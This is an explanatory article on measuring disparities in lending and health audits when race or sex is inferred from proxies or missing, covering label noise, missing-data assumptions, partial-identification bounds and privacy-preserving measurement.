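Xin and colleagues tested this by matching each of 1.85 million North Carolina voters to an average car insurance quote. All quotes were for the same standard driver, with good credit and a clean record, so they varied only with ZIP code, age and sex. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white drivers. For the "mixing only" column, they replaced each person's premium with the average for that person's self-reported group, then ran the regression on race inferred by BIFSG. This shows the effect the wrong labels would have if they were unrelated to premiums within each true group.

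| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing only | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

Mixing people from different groups under one label shrinks every measured gap by itself. Of the people BIFSG labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black and 22% white, so their average premium was only $2.08 above the true white average. The people labelled white included 140,072 Black voters, which raised the recorded white average $0.37 above the true one. The measured gap was therefore $1.71, about two-thirds of the real gap.

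With the actual premiums, the gap for Black drivers was measured at $3.42, nearly 30% too high. The gap for the "other" group was also too high, while those for Asian and Hispanic drivers were too low. This probably has the same cause as in the two-neighbourhood example, since both BIFSG and the insurers' quotes depend on location. If premiums are lower in the mostly white areas where BIFSG tends to fail to identify Black drivers, the people still labelled Black are those with higher premiums.

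Inferred race still overstated the gap for Black drivers after controlling for other factors. With age and sex in the regression, the gap was $2.55 using self-reported race and $3.26 using inferred race. Adding each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment lowered the figures to $1.74 and $2.27, but the overstatement was still about 30%. For Asian and Hispanic drivers, the two estimates were within six cents of each other with the controls included. Location probably matters more in these data than in a real insurer's prices, which also depend on driving records and credit.

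An auditor can instead put the group probabilities into the regression. This works if surname and address are unrelated to the decision among people of the same race, which is nearly the reverse of what the weighted estimate requires. Under the race-only policy in the earlier table, approval rises from 46% in the poorer area to 54% in the richer one, while the probability of belonging to A rises from 30% to 70%. Dividing the 8-point rise in approval by the 40-point rise in probability gives the correct gap of 20 points between A and B. Under the income-only policy, the same calculation gives an impossible gap of 250 points.

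Real failures may be less obvious. Fisher and colleagues describe a simulation by Pace (2021) in which this regression measured a fee accurately when the fee depended on race, but was materially biased when the fee depended on neighbourhood income.

### True positive and false positive rates

The same shrinkage formula works for error rates if p_A and p_B are the shares of correct labels among the people the rate covers. For a true positive rate, those are the people who would repay, and for a false positive rate, the people who would default. The labeling errors must also be independent within each of these sets of people. Lamy and colleagues prove the version for true positive rates.

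The same group labels can distort gaps in true and false positive rates by different amounts. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 9,000 from A and 1,000 from B, and that half of A but only a quarter of B would repay. One group label in ten is wrong, at random. Among those who would repay, recorded group B has 225 true members and 450 people from A, so only a third of its labels are right. Among those who would default, it has 675 true members and 450 people from A, so 60% are right. A true 10-point gap in each rate would appear as about 3.3 points for true positives and 5.8 for false positives. An auditor checking equalized odds might conclude that the model's main problem was its false positives, even though the true gaps were the same size.

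### Why a better predictor can give a worse audit

Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) prove in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* that choosing the most accurate available predictor of group can be a mistake. To adapt their counterexample to lending, suppose a lender gets 600 applicants and approves every homeowner and nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
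|---|---|---|
| Would repay, owns a home | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay, rents | 100 | 100 |
| Would default, owns a home | 100 | 0 |
| Would default, rents | 0 | 100 |

Suppose a lender gives loans to all home owners and no renters, and half of the people who would repay in each group own their homes. The true positive rate is then 50% in both groups, so the gap is zero. An auditor who has to guess people's groups from home ownership is most accurate when labelling owners A and renters B, which is right for two-thirds of applicants. But everyone labelled A gets a loan and nobody labelled B does, so the measured gap is 100 percentage points. Labels assigned by coin toss would be right only half the time, but the measured gap would average zero.

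The accurate predictor fails because it uses the same information as the lender. Features that help predict group membership, such as income or address, often affect decisions too. Adding them can reduce the number of wrong labels while making the remaining errors more closely related to the decision. Better prediction still helps when the errors stay independent, because it normally raises p_A and p_B, and perfect prediction removes the problem.

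Weighting would help in this example only if it used A's share of the homeowners who would repay, which is half, rather than its share of all homeowners, which is two-thirds. Using half gives the correct gap of zero in true positive rates, while using two-thirds gives a gap of 33 points. Measuring gaps in error rates therefore requires probabilities that are calibrated among people with the same outcome. BISG can't ensure this because its census tables don't record who repays loans.

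Awasthi and colleagues also compared seven predictors of sex on a standard dataset of US adults, using the task of identifying people who earn more than $50,000. The true gap in true positive rates between men and women was 11.5 points. The least accurate predictor, which was right 82.7% of the time, gave the closest estimate, 12.0 points. Another, which was right 83.8% of the time, gave an estimate of 20.5 points. Two predictors with nearly equal accuracy can therefore produce very different estimates of the gap. All seven were within two points of one another in accuracy, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much a large improvement in accuracy would help.

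Even when errors are independent, the total number of mistakes doesn't determine how accurate an audit will be. Suppose 100 people in each group would repay and a predictor gets the group wrong for 60 of the 200. If it mislabels 30 from each group, the auditor sees 40% of the true gap in true positive rates. If all 60 mistakes are members of B recorded as A, everyone recorded as B really belongs there, and the auditor sees 62.5%. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, when the groups have equal numbers of people who would repay, concentrating a given number of errors in one group always gives the least distorted gap. The advantage is small for accurate predictors. With 20 mistakes instead of 60, the figures are 80% and 83%. Still, a predictor with equal error rates for both groups, which many people would consider fairer, can be worse for measuring unfairness.

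## What if membership is missing for some people?

US mortgage lenders may ask applicants for their race, but some applicants leave the question blank. The simplest approach is to drop those people and compare everyone else. Whether this gives the right result depends on why they didn't answer.

### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Race is missing completely at random if every applicant is equally likely to decline to state it. It is missing at random if the chance of declining depends only on information the lender has for everyone, such as income or the loan decision. It is missing not at random if the chance depends on race even among applicants for whom that information is identical.

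These names are misleading, because data missing "at random" can bias an audit and data missing "not at random" can leave it unbiased. The table uses the 200 applicants from the first section, where the lender approved 60 of 100 in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. In each case, some applicants don't report their race, and the auditor drops them. Gaps are A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points.

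| Who declines to state their race | Kind of missingness | Approval gap | True positive gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Half of everyone | Completely at random | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Half of those the lender turned down | At random | 17.9 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Half of those who would default | At random, if outcomes are on file | 18.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Half of group B | Not at random | 20 | 10 | 10 |
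| Half of those in B the lender turned down | Not at random | 2.9 | −2.4 | −3.3 |

Dropping people who don't report their group doesn't bias demographic disparity, the gap in approval rates, if approved and rejected applicants within each true group are equally likely to report it. Losing half of group B at random therefore only makes the estimate less precise. Error rates are unbiased if approved and rejected applicants with the same group and outcome are equally likely to report. They stay correct when people who would default are less likely to report, but the approval gap doesn't. The bias is worst when reporting depends on group and decision together. For example, if half of B's rejected applicants are missing from the audit, a 20-point approval gap almost vanishes and both error-rate gaps change sign.

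*The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) generalises this reasoning, using causal graphs (diagrams of what influences what) to work out which quantities an analyst can recover from incomplete data.

### What 200 blanks can hide

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 didn't disclose their group.

| | Approved | Turned down | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
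| Known members of A | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| Known members of B | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Undisclosed | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The gap among people who answered is 10 points. If all 100 undisclosed approvals went to members of A and all 100 undisclosed refusals to members of B, the true rates would be 340 of 500 (68%) and 200 of 500 (40%), a gap of 28 points. If the approvals all went to members of B and the refusals to members of A, the rates would be 240 of 500 (48%) and 300 of 500 (60%), a gap of −12 points. The data are consistent with any gap between these two.

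Both extremes are far-fetched, but the same arithmetic shows what would overturn the finding. If the undisclosed people include 100 members of each group, the gap disappears only if the lender approved 30% of those in A and 70% of those in B. An auditor may find that implausible, but that judgment has to rest on information outside the data.

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for the uncertainty from missing group membership. For the 800 people who answered, it runs from about 3 to 17 points. It would shrink with more applicants, but the range from −12 to 28 points would stay the same if a fifth of them still didn't answer.

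If race is missing completely at random, people who reported it and people who didn't should have similar approval rates. The lender can check this, and here the rates are 55% and 50%, a difference small enough to be chance. But no test on the lender's file can distinguish "missing at random" from "missing not at random", because it would need the missing answers.

### Four ways to handle the blanks

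Dropping the 200 people gives a gap of 10 points. Putting them in an "unknown" category gives the same gap between A and B, so it requires the same assumption about who didn't answer, but it lets readers see how many people didn't answer and how they fared. It also lets a regression include these people when race is only a control variable, though it controls for race imperfectly because the category mixes several races.

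Reweighting lets the people who answered stand in for similar people who didn't. Each person who answered gets a weight of 1 divided by the estimated chance that someone like them would answer:

approval rate of a group = sum of its approved members' weights / sum of all its known members' weights

Suppose, as in the first table, that half of all rejected applicants did not state their group. Each rejected applicant then had a 50% chance of answering, so the lender counts each one who answered twice. This restores the correct 40 refusals in A and 60 in B, and the 20-point gap between them. But if only B's rejected applicants withheld their group, and half of them did so, the lender knows only that 70 of the 100 rejected applicants answered. It gives each of those 70 a weight of 1.43 regardless of group, and the estimated gap stays at 2.9 points.

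Reweighting assumes that race is missing at random given the information used for the weights, and that the estimated chances of answering are right. It also needs every kind of person to have a reasonable chance of answering. *Multiple Imputation of Missing Race and Ethnicity in CDC COVID-19 Case-Level Surveillance* reports that race was missing for 35.8% of US COVID-19 cases up to September 2020, but for 99.99% of cases in Oklahoma. Reweighting the Oklahoma data would make each case with known race stand in for about 10,000 cases.

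In *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, Zhang and Long (2021) proved the first guarantees for assessing fairness from complete cases (people with no missing values). They studied the difference in a model's accuracy between two groups. Their limit on the error has one part that shrinks as the smaller group grows and another that depends on how far the weights are from the correct ones. In a simulation with 50,000 people in each group, the true accuracy gap was about 13 points, and the guarantee placed it between 0 and 25 points with 95% confidence.

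They also deleted values from real criminal records in Broward County, Florida, so they could compare each estimate with the truth. When values were missing at random, the average error was 1.5 points without weights and 1.2 with weights from logistic regression, a standard statistical model. Weights from a support vector machine, a more flexible method, gave an average error of 46.5 points. When values were missing not at random, weights from logistic regression barely helped, reducing the error from 5.3 points to 5.1.

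The guarantee doesn't directly apply when race is missing. In these experiments, the group was always known, and the missing values were features or outcomes. The weights could also depend on the group, and such weights can't be assigned to people whose group is unknown. Later work such as *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (2023) also concerns missing input features.

Multiple imputation fills in the blanks instead. A model estimates each person's chance of belonging to each group, and a random draw from those chances assigns the person to one. The analyst repeats this to create m completed datasets, calculates the gap in each and averages the results. The differences between datasets show how much uncertainty the blanks add:

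total variance = average variance within a dataset + (1 + 1/m) × variance between datasets

Imputing race assumes that it is missing at random given the model's inputs, and those inputs must include the approval decision. Among the 800 applicants whose race is known, 54.5% of those approved and 44.4% of those rejected belong to A. Filling in the 200 missing values at those rates gives an approval gap of 10.0 points on average. A model that ignores the decision would assign half of the approved and half of the rejected applicants with missing race to A. The imputed members of both groups would then have the same 50% approval rate, which would pull the estimated gap down to 8 points.

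Using the decision to guess someone's race copies the disparity found among people who answered to those who didn't, which can look circular. But leaving the decision out assumes that people who didn't answer had no disparity beyond what the model's other inputs predict, which is a stranger assumption. Adding names and addresses helps only with the part of the disparity associated with them. The weighted estimate in the previous section has the same weakness.

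The variance formula can't detect a wrong model either. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates*, Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that uncertainty about BISG's probabilities usually matters little, and that bias is probably the larger source of error. Close agreement between imputed datasets is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right.

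### Who leaves the question blank

Many people with no recorded race did not refuse to give it. *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records* (Dean and Ruddle, 2026) examined 24.2 million visits to emergency care in England and found that ethnicity was unknown for 14.9%. About half of these records were coded as the patient choosing not to answer, and most of the rest as staff not asking or the patient being unable to answer. This breakdown depends on staff using the codes properly, and the Bank of America case shows that they may not.

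The treatment site was the best predictor of unknown ethnicity. The share with unknown ethnicity was 39.7% at independent providers and 12.6% at acute hospital trusts. It was also higher for patients with minor conditions (19.1%) than for very urgent cases (10.8%), and for people who came once in the year (17.2%) than for those who came more than ten times (9.4%). *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records* found a similar pattern across England's health records, where people without a recorded ethnicity were younger, more often male and had fewer illnesses.

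None of this shows which ethnic groups the people with missing data belong to. Ouyang and colleagues could find this out in a US study because they linked health records to census answers. Race was missing from the health records of 17.7% of white patients, 35.2% of Asian patients and 39.1% of Pacific Islander patients. Missing data was also related to health within a group. Among white patients, 7.1% of those with no recorded race had type 2 diabetes, compared with 11.5% overall. Dropping patients with no recorded race therefore biases the estimates from these records.

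### How the treatment of missing data changed audits

When Ouyang and colleagues used census answers instead of the race in health records, the diabetes gap between Pacific Islander and white patients grew from 1.4 to 5.5 points. Missing data explain only part of the increase. The white rate fell from 12.4% to 11.5%, mainly because the new figure included people with no race in their health records. The Pacific Islander rate rose from 13.7% to 17.0% because of patients whose census answer differed from the race in their health record. Pacific Islanders with no recorded race had a rate of 13.0%, so including them can't have raised the group's rate.

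Race is sometimes recorded too late for an audit to use. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied 5.3 million US primary care patients whose race was eventually recorded, and found that it was recorded late for 73% of them. The paper then reconstructed an audit of early 2018 using the data available at the time, when race was missing for 41% of the patients covered, and compared it with the same audit once the data were complete.

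The early audit understated the share of patients who had a common diabetes test by 5.3 percentage points for both Black and white patients, and by 5.6 points for Hispanic patients. These errors were nearly equal, so they largely cancelled out when the groups were compared. They cancelled out less reliably in smaller areas. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 points.

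The patients with late records had more visits and worse health, the opposite of the English patients with no recorded ethnicity. One reason may be that patients have to come back before anyone can fill in a blank, and sicker patients come back more often. An auditor can't assume that missing data always bias estimates in the same direction.

Gosciak and colleagues also tried weighting patients by their BIFSG probabilities. This reduced the average error in the groups' rates for all six health measures, although it often overestimated the rates of minority groups. It significantly reduced the average error in the gaps between groups for only three. BIFSG doesn't use the health outcome, so it has the same flaw as an imputation model that leaves out the decision.

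The most extreme example is *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026), which took patients' race from clinical documents and found it missing for 86.9% of 7,166 cases. The paper is Anterior's study of the software it sells for prior authorisation, in which a US health insurer checks whether treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay. It counted an error whenever the software disagreed with a nurse reviewer.

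The comparison by race excluded patients whose race was unknown, which left 757 white and 164 non-white patients. The error rate was 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, and the 95% interval for the difference (non-white minus white) ran from −4.8 to 3.7 percentage points. That interval covers only sampling error among patients whose race was known. If all patients are included, the same arithmetic as for the 1,000 applicants shows that the error rate for non-white patients could be anywhere from 37 points lower to 70 points higher than for white patients.

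When race or income was only a control variable, Selvaraj and colleagues labeled missing values "unknown" and kept those cases, then repeated the analysis without them. Income was itself estimated from the type of insurance. They had decided in advance that a gap of up to 5 points in either direction was too small to matter. All the estimates in the table control for the medical guideline that applied.

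| Gap in error rates | "Unknown" category kept | Unknowns dropped |
|---|---|---|
| By age, controlling for race | 0.3 (−0.9 to 1.6) | 1.2 (−3.0 to 5.5) |
| By income, controlling for race | −0.3 (−2.6 to 2.3) | 0.4 (−8.4 to 12.7) |
| By race, controlling for income | −0.1 (−5.8 to 4.7) | −3.9 (−12.7 to 4.2) |

Dropping the unknowns changed the findings on age and income from "no meaningful gap" to inconclusive. The finding on race was inconclusive with or without them, as the company acknowledges. A model imputing race would have had only 164 non-white patients to learn from. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that methods for predicting missing groups can fail when most labels are absent.

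*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) proposes that every audit publish the number of unknown records, say whether labels went missing at random or more often in some groups, and identify whose labels are missing. Counting the unknowns is easy, and New York City already requires it in audits of hiring software. The other two usually require outside information, such as the census answers that Ouyang and colleagues linked to health records.

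## What can an audit prove when decisions and true groups are never seen together?

The car lender can't link its decisions to applicants' census answers the way Ouyang and colleagues linked health records. It has one file with applicants' surnames, addresses and loan decisions. A second file, built from census tables, gives the racial make-up of people with each surname and address but contains no loan decisions. Kallus and colleagues treat this as a problem of combining two datasets that share only the proxies, here surname and address, and work out which disparities are consistent with both.

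### One unknown in every cell

Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 applicants, 30 of them in group B, and the lender approved 60. Address is the only proxy, so the neighbourhood is a single cell. Let x be the number of approvals that went to group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 − x | x | 60 |
| Declined | 10 + x | 30 − x | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The lender's file gives the row totals and the census file gives the column totals, but neither gives x, which could be anything from 0 to 30. If x is 0, the approval rates are 86% for A and 0% for B, a gap of 86 percentage points. If x is 30, they are 43% and 100%, a gap of −57 points. Adding a million applicants in the same proportions would not change the range of possible gaps.

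Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable when even unlimited data can't determine its value. Finding the range of values that fit the data is called partial identification. Kallus and colleagues prove that the two files alone can identify demographic disparity only if, in practically every cell, everyone belongs to the same group or everyone gets the same decision.

The "income only" policy from the earlier table of lending policies meets this condition. The lender approved everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, so the gap must be 40 points. The auditor's own data therefore rule out the thresholded estimate of 100 points.

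Otherwise, an audit needs an assumption to produce a single figure. If decision and group are independent within each cell, B gets 30% of the 60 approvals, so x is 18 and the gap is zero. The weighted estimate relies on this assumption, which Kallus and colleagues think is often unrealistic. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), which also combines an institution's records with public data such as a census, offers either a single estimate under independence or the set of feasible values without it.

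Regression on the group probabilities doesn't need independence within cells. But Fisher and colleagues show that even when the regression's own assumption holds, its estimates become unreliable if the probabilities barely vary. Suppose two neighbourhoods are 51% and 49% group A. The regression divides the difference in their approval rates by 0.02, so a sampling error of one percentage point in that difference becomes an error of 50 points in the estimated gap.

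### The range for a whole file

The limits on x are an instance of the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities, which bound how far two categories can overlap when only their sizes are known. Let p be a group's share of a cell and q the cell's approval rate. The share of the cell that is both in the group and approved can't be larger than p or q. If p and q add up to more than 100%, the excess must be overlap. So:

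max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share in the group and approved ≤ min(p, q)

To get a group's lowest possible approval rate, average the lower limit over all cells, weighted by their numbers of applicants, and divide by the group's share of all applicants. The upper limit gives its highest possible rate in the same way. With two groups, the range for the gap is then:

smallest gap = lowest rate for A − highest rate for B

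largest gap = highest rate for A − lowest rate for B

Each of these combinations can occur, because any approval that doesn't go to A goes to B. Kallus and colleagues prove that every gap between the two ends of the range fits the data and no gap outside them does, so only more data or assumptions could narrow it.

Now suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 applicants each. Group B makes up 5% of the first and 95% of the second, and the lender approves 80% of applicants in the first and 50% in the second.

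| | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in A, B | 95, 5 | 5, 95 | 100, 100 |
| Approvals | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Approvals that could be A's | 75 to 80 | 0 to 5 | 75 to 85 |
| Approvals that could be B's | 0 to 5 | 45 to 50 | 45 to 55 |

Group B did worse by at least 75 − 55 = 20 points and at most 85 − 45 = 40, whoever got the loans within each neighbourhood. The weighted estimate is 27 points. A weighted estimate always falls inside the range because it is based on independence between loan decisions and group membership within each neighbourhood, which is one of the possibilities the data allow.

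Rearranging the limits shows what makes a range wide:

width = average over cells of the smallest of p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q, multiplied by (1 / A's share of applicants + 1 / B's share)

In the two neighbourhoods the smallest figure is 5%, so the width is 0.05 × (2 + 2), or 20 points. In the single neighbourhood the smallest figure is 30%, which gives a width of 143 points. A proxy can therefore narrow the range by predicting either the group or the decision. Small groups are a particular problem because the lender might have approved all of their members or none. If a tenth of a county's applicants are Black and the lender approves 80% of all applicants, the range is 111 points wide.

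Adding a proxy can narrow the range but never widen it, sampling error aside. But the proxy has to be in both files. The lender has credit scores, which should predict its decisions well, but the census has no table of credit scores by race.

Kallus and colleagues also assume that people with the same proxies have the same racial mix in both files, but applicants can differ from residents. Suppose 95% of the second neighbourhood's residents belong to B but only 80% of its applicants do. The correct range is then about 1 to 52 points, but an auditor who used the census shares would report 20 to 40. Using a range avoids assuming who got the loans within a cell, but it doesn't correct inaccurate BISG probabilities.

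### Mortgages and warfarin

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, made by white, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. The applicants had reported their race, so the true gap was known, but the calculation treated race and decisions as if they came from separate files. The records had no surnames, so the proxies for race were county, income or both.

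Every range comparing one group with everyone else contained both the true gap and zero. Income alone gave the widest ranges. County gave narrower ones, and adding income to county barely narrowed them further. All the proxies predicted the lenders' decisions poorly, so any narrowing had to come from predicting race.

The ranges were wide mainly because of the missing link between race and decision. Sampling error was small by comparison. (The confidence intervals cover the whole range with at least 95% probability in large samples. They require few applicants to be in cells where p is almost equal to q, or where p and q add up to almost exactly 100%, because the formula for the limits switches there.)

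For the income proxy, they also tried assuming that the link between race and decision changes only gradually as income rises. Under this assumption, the white approval rate was either higher than the Black rate or about the same, but the size of any gap was still unclear. The direction of the gap between white applicants and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants was also unclear. This test was generous, since they made the assumption as strict as it could be without contradicting the data. An auditor would have no way to check that the link really changes so gradually.

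The second study, of the anti-clotting drug warfarin, gave much clearer answers. The right dose of warfarin varies greatly between patients. Kallus and colleagues built a model to recommend a high dose (over 35 mg a week) or a low one, using records of 4,891 white, Black and Asian patients whose correct dose doctors had established over several weeks. They measured the gap in true positive rates, where a true positive is a patient who needs a high dose and is recommended one. They split the patients at random into two halves, using one as the file with doses and the other as the file with race.

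| Comparison of true positive rates | Genetic proxies | Genetic proxies and current medications |
|---|---|---|
| Asian patients and all others | Lower for Asian patients | Lower for Asian patients |
| White and Asian patients | Higher for white patients | Higher for white patients, by a clearly large amount |
| Black patients and all others | Direction unclear | Higher for Black patients |
| White and Black patients | Direction unclear | Direction unclear |

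The last two rows are compatible because "all others" includes the Asian patients, who had the low rate. The genetic proxies worked well because the variants are strongly related to both race and the dose a patient needs. Few auditors will have proxies this strong. The random split also guaranteed that both files described the same population, whereas census tables and loan applicant data may describe different ones.

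### Error rates and more than two groups

Approval gaps are the easiest case because the size of each group is known. True positive rates are harder because the auditor doesn't know how many members of each group would repay. They also require everyone's true outcome, which the warfarin study had but a lender doesn't.

Suppose the lender somehow knew who would repay. In the neighbourhood that is 5% group B, 70 of the 80 approved applicants and 10 of the 20 declined ones would repay. In the other, it is 40 of the 50 approved and 20 of the 50 declined. To find A's lowest possible true positive rate, give A as few of the approved repayers as the totals allow, and as many of the declined ones:

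lowest true positive rate for A = fewest approved repayers / (fewest approved repayers + most declined repayers) = 65 / (65 + 15) = 81%

B's highest possible rate is 75%, so the gap is at least 6 points. The opposite allocation gives a gap of 35 points. The range for the true positive gap is 29 points wide, compared with 20 points for the approval gap in the same neighbourhoods. Kallus and colleagues prove that this calculation gives the exact range when there are two groups.

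With three groups, calculating a separate range for each pair can mislead. Suppose a neighbourhood has 60 applicants in A, 20 in B and 20 in C, and the lender declines 20 people. The gap between A and B is 100 points if all 20 are in B, and the gap between A and C is 100 points if all 20 are in C. Both gaps can't be 100 points at once, because that would take at least 40 refusals. The auditor therefore needs the combinations of gaps that can occur together, which form a region on a graph instead of an interval.

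To map this region, Kallus and colleagues choose many weighted combinations of the gaps, find the largest possible value of each, and draw the area these limits enclose. For approval rates, each search is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. For error rates, each search involves several ratios whose denominators are also unknown, and solving it exactly is generally impractical. They therefore fix the number of repayers in each group at a trial value, solve the resulting linear program, and repeat for a grid of values. The boundary of the true region may bend inward in places, so the enclosed area can include combinations that the data rule out.

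Fan, Pass and Shi (2025, *Partial Identification in Moment Models with Incomplete Data via Optimal Transport*) treat the missing link between decisions and true groups as an optimal transport problem, which looks for the way of matching two distributions that minimizes a chosen quantity. Here, that is the quantity the auditor wants to bound. Their method covers a broad class of statistics, including two fairness measures. For some of these statistics, they prove that the region of values consistent with the data is convex, meaning it has no dents, and that solving a transport problem is enough to trace its boundary.

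### The worst case for equalized odds

These methods need an accurate group probability for every combination of proxies, which is unrealistic when the proxy is an X-ray image. In *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2023), the auditor needs only a predictor that assigns each person one recorded group, and its error rate in each direction. The auditor combines these error rates with the model's results for the recorded groups to calculate the largest possible gaps in true and false positive rates.

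Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants would repay, and 250 of them are recorded in each group. The lender approves 80% of the repayers in each recorded group, so the recorded gap in true positive rates is zero. The group predictor is 98% accurate, so it mislabels 20 applicants, recording 10 members of B as A and 10 members of A as B. In the worst case, all 20 would repay, and the lender approved the 10 from B and declined the 10 from A. The true rates are then 190 of 250 (76%) for A and 210 of 250 (84%) for B, so a 2% error rate can hide a gap of 8 percentage points.

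If all 20 errors are instead members of B recorded as A, the true gap could range from 3 points in B's favour to 13 in A's. This range is about as wide as before but no longer centred on zero. The lender could reduce the worst-case gap to about 8 points by approving somewhat fewer of the repayers recorded as A. Bharti and colleagues prove that equal rates for the recorded groups give the smallest worst-case gap when errors in the two directions are equally common, but generally not otherwise. Some training methods use worst-case limits of this kind to choose a model.

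The formula applies only if the predictor is accurate enough. Among people with a given outcome in each recorded group, the number of approvals and the number of refusals must each be at least the number of wrong labels in that recorded group. An auditor can check this condition, unlike independence. The condition failed for false positives in a test on Californian health insurance data, even with a very accurate predictor of sex, because the model being audited made so few false positives.

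The condition held for a model that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays. A second model predicted each patient's sex from the image and was wrong 2.3% of the time. That error rate was low enough to guarantee that the true positive rates for men and women differed by no more than about 10 points. Bharti and colleagues then adjusted the first model's decisions to minimise the largest possible gap, which lowered the guaranteed limit to 6 points with a small loss of accuracy. Equalising the rates for the predicted sexes instead gave a weaker guarantee but a smaller true gap. An auditor who didn't know the patients' sex would see only the guarantees, and so couldn't tell that equalising the rates had worked better.

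### Are the ranges too wide to use?

All the mortgage ranges included zero, so they don't establish a disparity. Kallus and colleagues argue that a wide range is still useful as a warning against drawing conclusions from weak data, and that it can show a disparity if it lies well away from zero. The second point is stronger. If the range is 20 to 40 points, the lender can't object that the auditor wrongly assumed who got the loans in each neighbourhood, because the auditor made no such assumption. The lender would have to dispute the group shares or the data.

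Sometimes an audit can prove a minimum level of unfairness from totals alone. In *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics*, Sabato and Yom-Tov (2026) used only population-level figures to calculate the least unfairness a classifier could have, and found that this lower limit was close to the true value in practical settings. One system they checked identifies patients from their internet searches.

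But an audit can prove only some kinds of unfairness this way. The two files are always consistent with decisions being independent of race within each cell of people who share a surname and address, so they can never prove that a lender treats those people differently because of race. A range excludes zero only when approval rates differ between places or surnames with different racial mixes. Under the "race only" policy from the earlier table, the lender approves 60% of A and 40% of B in both neighbourhoods. The true gap is 20 points, but the range runs from −52 to 68. Regulators who acted only when a range excluded zero would miss this lender, although it discriminates more directly than one that favours rich neighbourhoods.

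A range that includes zero is therefore not evidence of fairness. As with undisclosed group membership, ruling out the less plausible values requires outside information, such as a labelled subsample that shows decisions and true groups together.

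## What data or assumptions give an audit a usable estimate?

An auditor who knows how often each group's labels are wrong can correct a measured disparity with simple arithmetic. Without known error rates, the auditor needs a sample of true labels or an assumption about how names, places and decisions are related.

### Known error rates

An earlier example had 900 applicants in group A and 100 in group B, with true approval rates of 60% and 40% and one label in ten wrong at random. The lender's file shows 180 members of B, 90 of them approved, so B's approval rate looks like 50%. A lender that knows the error rate can work backwards. The people recorded as B are 90% of the true members of B plus 10% of everyone else, so:

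true members of B = (recorded members of B − 10% of all applicants) / (90% − 10%) = (180 − 100) / 0.8 = 100

The same calculation for the 580 approved applicants gives (90 − 58) / 0.8 = 40 approvals for B. B's approval rate is therefore 40%, and the gap is 20 points instead of the 9.8 in the file.

With more groups, the auditor puts the error rates in an error matrix E, which has a row for each true group and a column for each recorded group, and inverts it:

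true counts = recorded counts × E⁻¹

The auditor does this once for all applicants and once for the approved ones. Using the same matrix both times is valid only if labelling error is independent of the decision. The error rates also have to be right. Correcting for a 10% error rate gives an estimated gap of 26 points if the real rate is 8%, and 16 points if it is 12%. A two-point mistake in the error rate is easy to make, since a rate of 10% measured on 500 people has a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

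The correction makes the estimate less precise even when the error rates are known exactly. This loss of precision is easiest to see with randomized response, which LinkedIn uses to randomly alter its survey answers. With two groups instead of six, the technique keeps each label with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and otherwise switches it, so a smaller ε means more privacy.

At ε = 1, 73.1% of labels stay the same. If the groups are equal in size, the measured gap is on average 2 × 0.731 − 1 = 46.2% of the true gap. Dividing by 0.462 removes the bias but makes the sampling error 2.16 times as large. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the auditor needs 2.16², or about 4.7, times as many people to restore the original precision. For the 200 applicants in the first section, the 95% interval of roughly 6 to 34 points would widen to roughly −10 to 50 points. If group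 B were a tenth of applicants, the auditor would need about 11 times as many people.

### Private measurement at LinkedIn

Osoba and colleagues describe how LinkedIn combines randomized response with encryption. LinkedIn considered its survey of members' race too small and too self-selected to use alone. Statistical adjustments for self-selection got the direction of disparities right, but the size of those disparities was hard to calibrate. The company also didn't want to store any member's race label, even a deliberately falsified one.

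In its solution, two teams calculate each disparity without seeing each other's data. The fairness team holds the randomized survey answers and the BISG probabilities. It combines them and keeps the resulting probabilities from getting too close to 0 or 1. The product team holds the tested system's scores and outcomes. Both teams encrypt the member IDs with a method that gives the same result whichever team encrypts first, so they can match records without revealing their member lists.

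The product team also encrypts the outcomes in a way that still allows addition. The fairness team multiplies each encrypted outcome by the member's group probability and adds up the results without being able to read them. The product team then decrypts only the totals, and the system deletes all member-level data. LinkedIn has used this to test two ranking systems.

Meta adds privacy noise to the final totals, while LinkedIn randomizes each survey answer at the start. LinkedIn's method protects respondents more but makes the results less accurate. Encryption doesn't remove the usual bias of a weighted estimate.

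### Checking two signs with a labelled subsample

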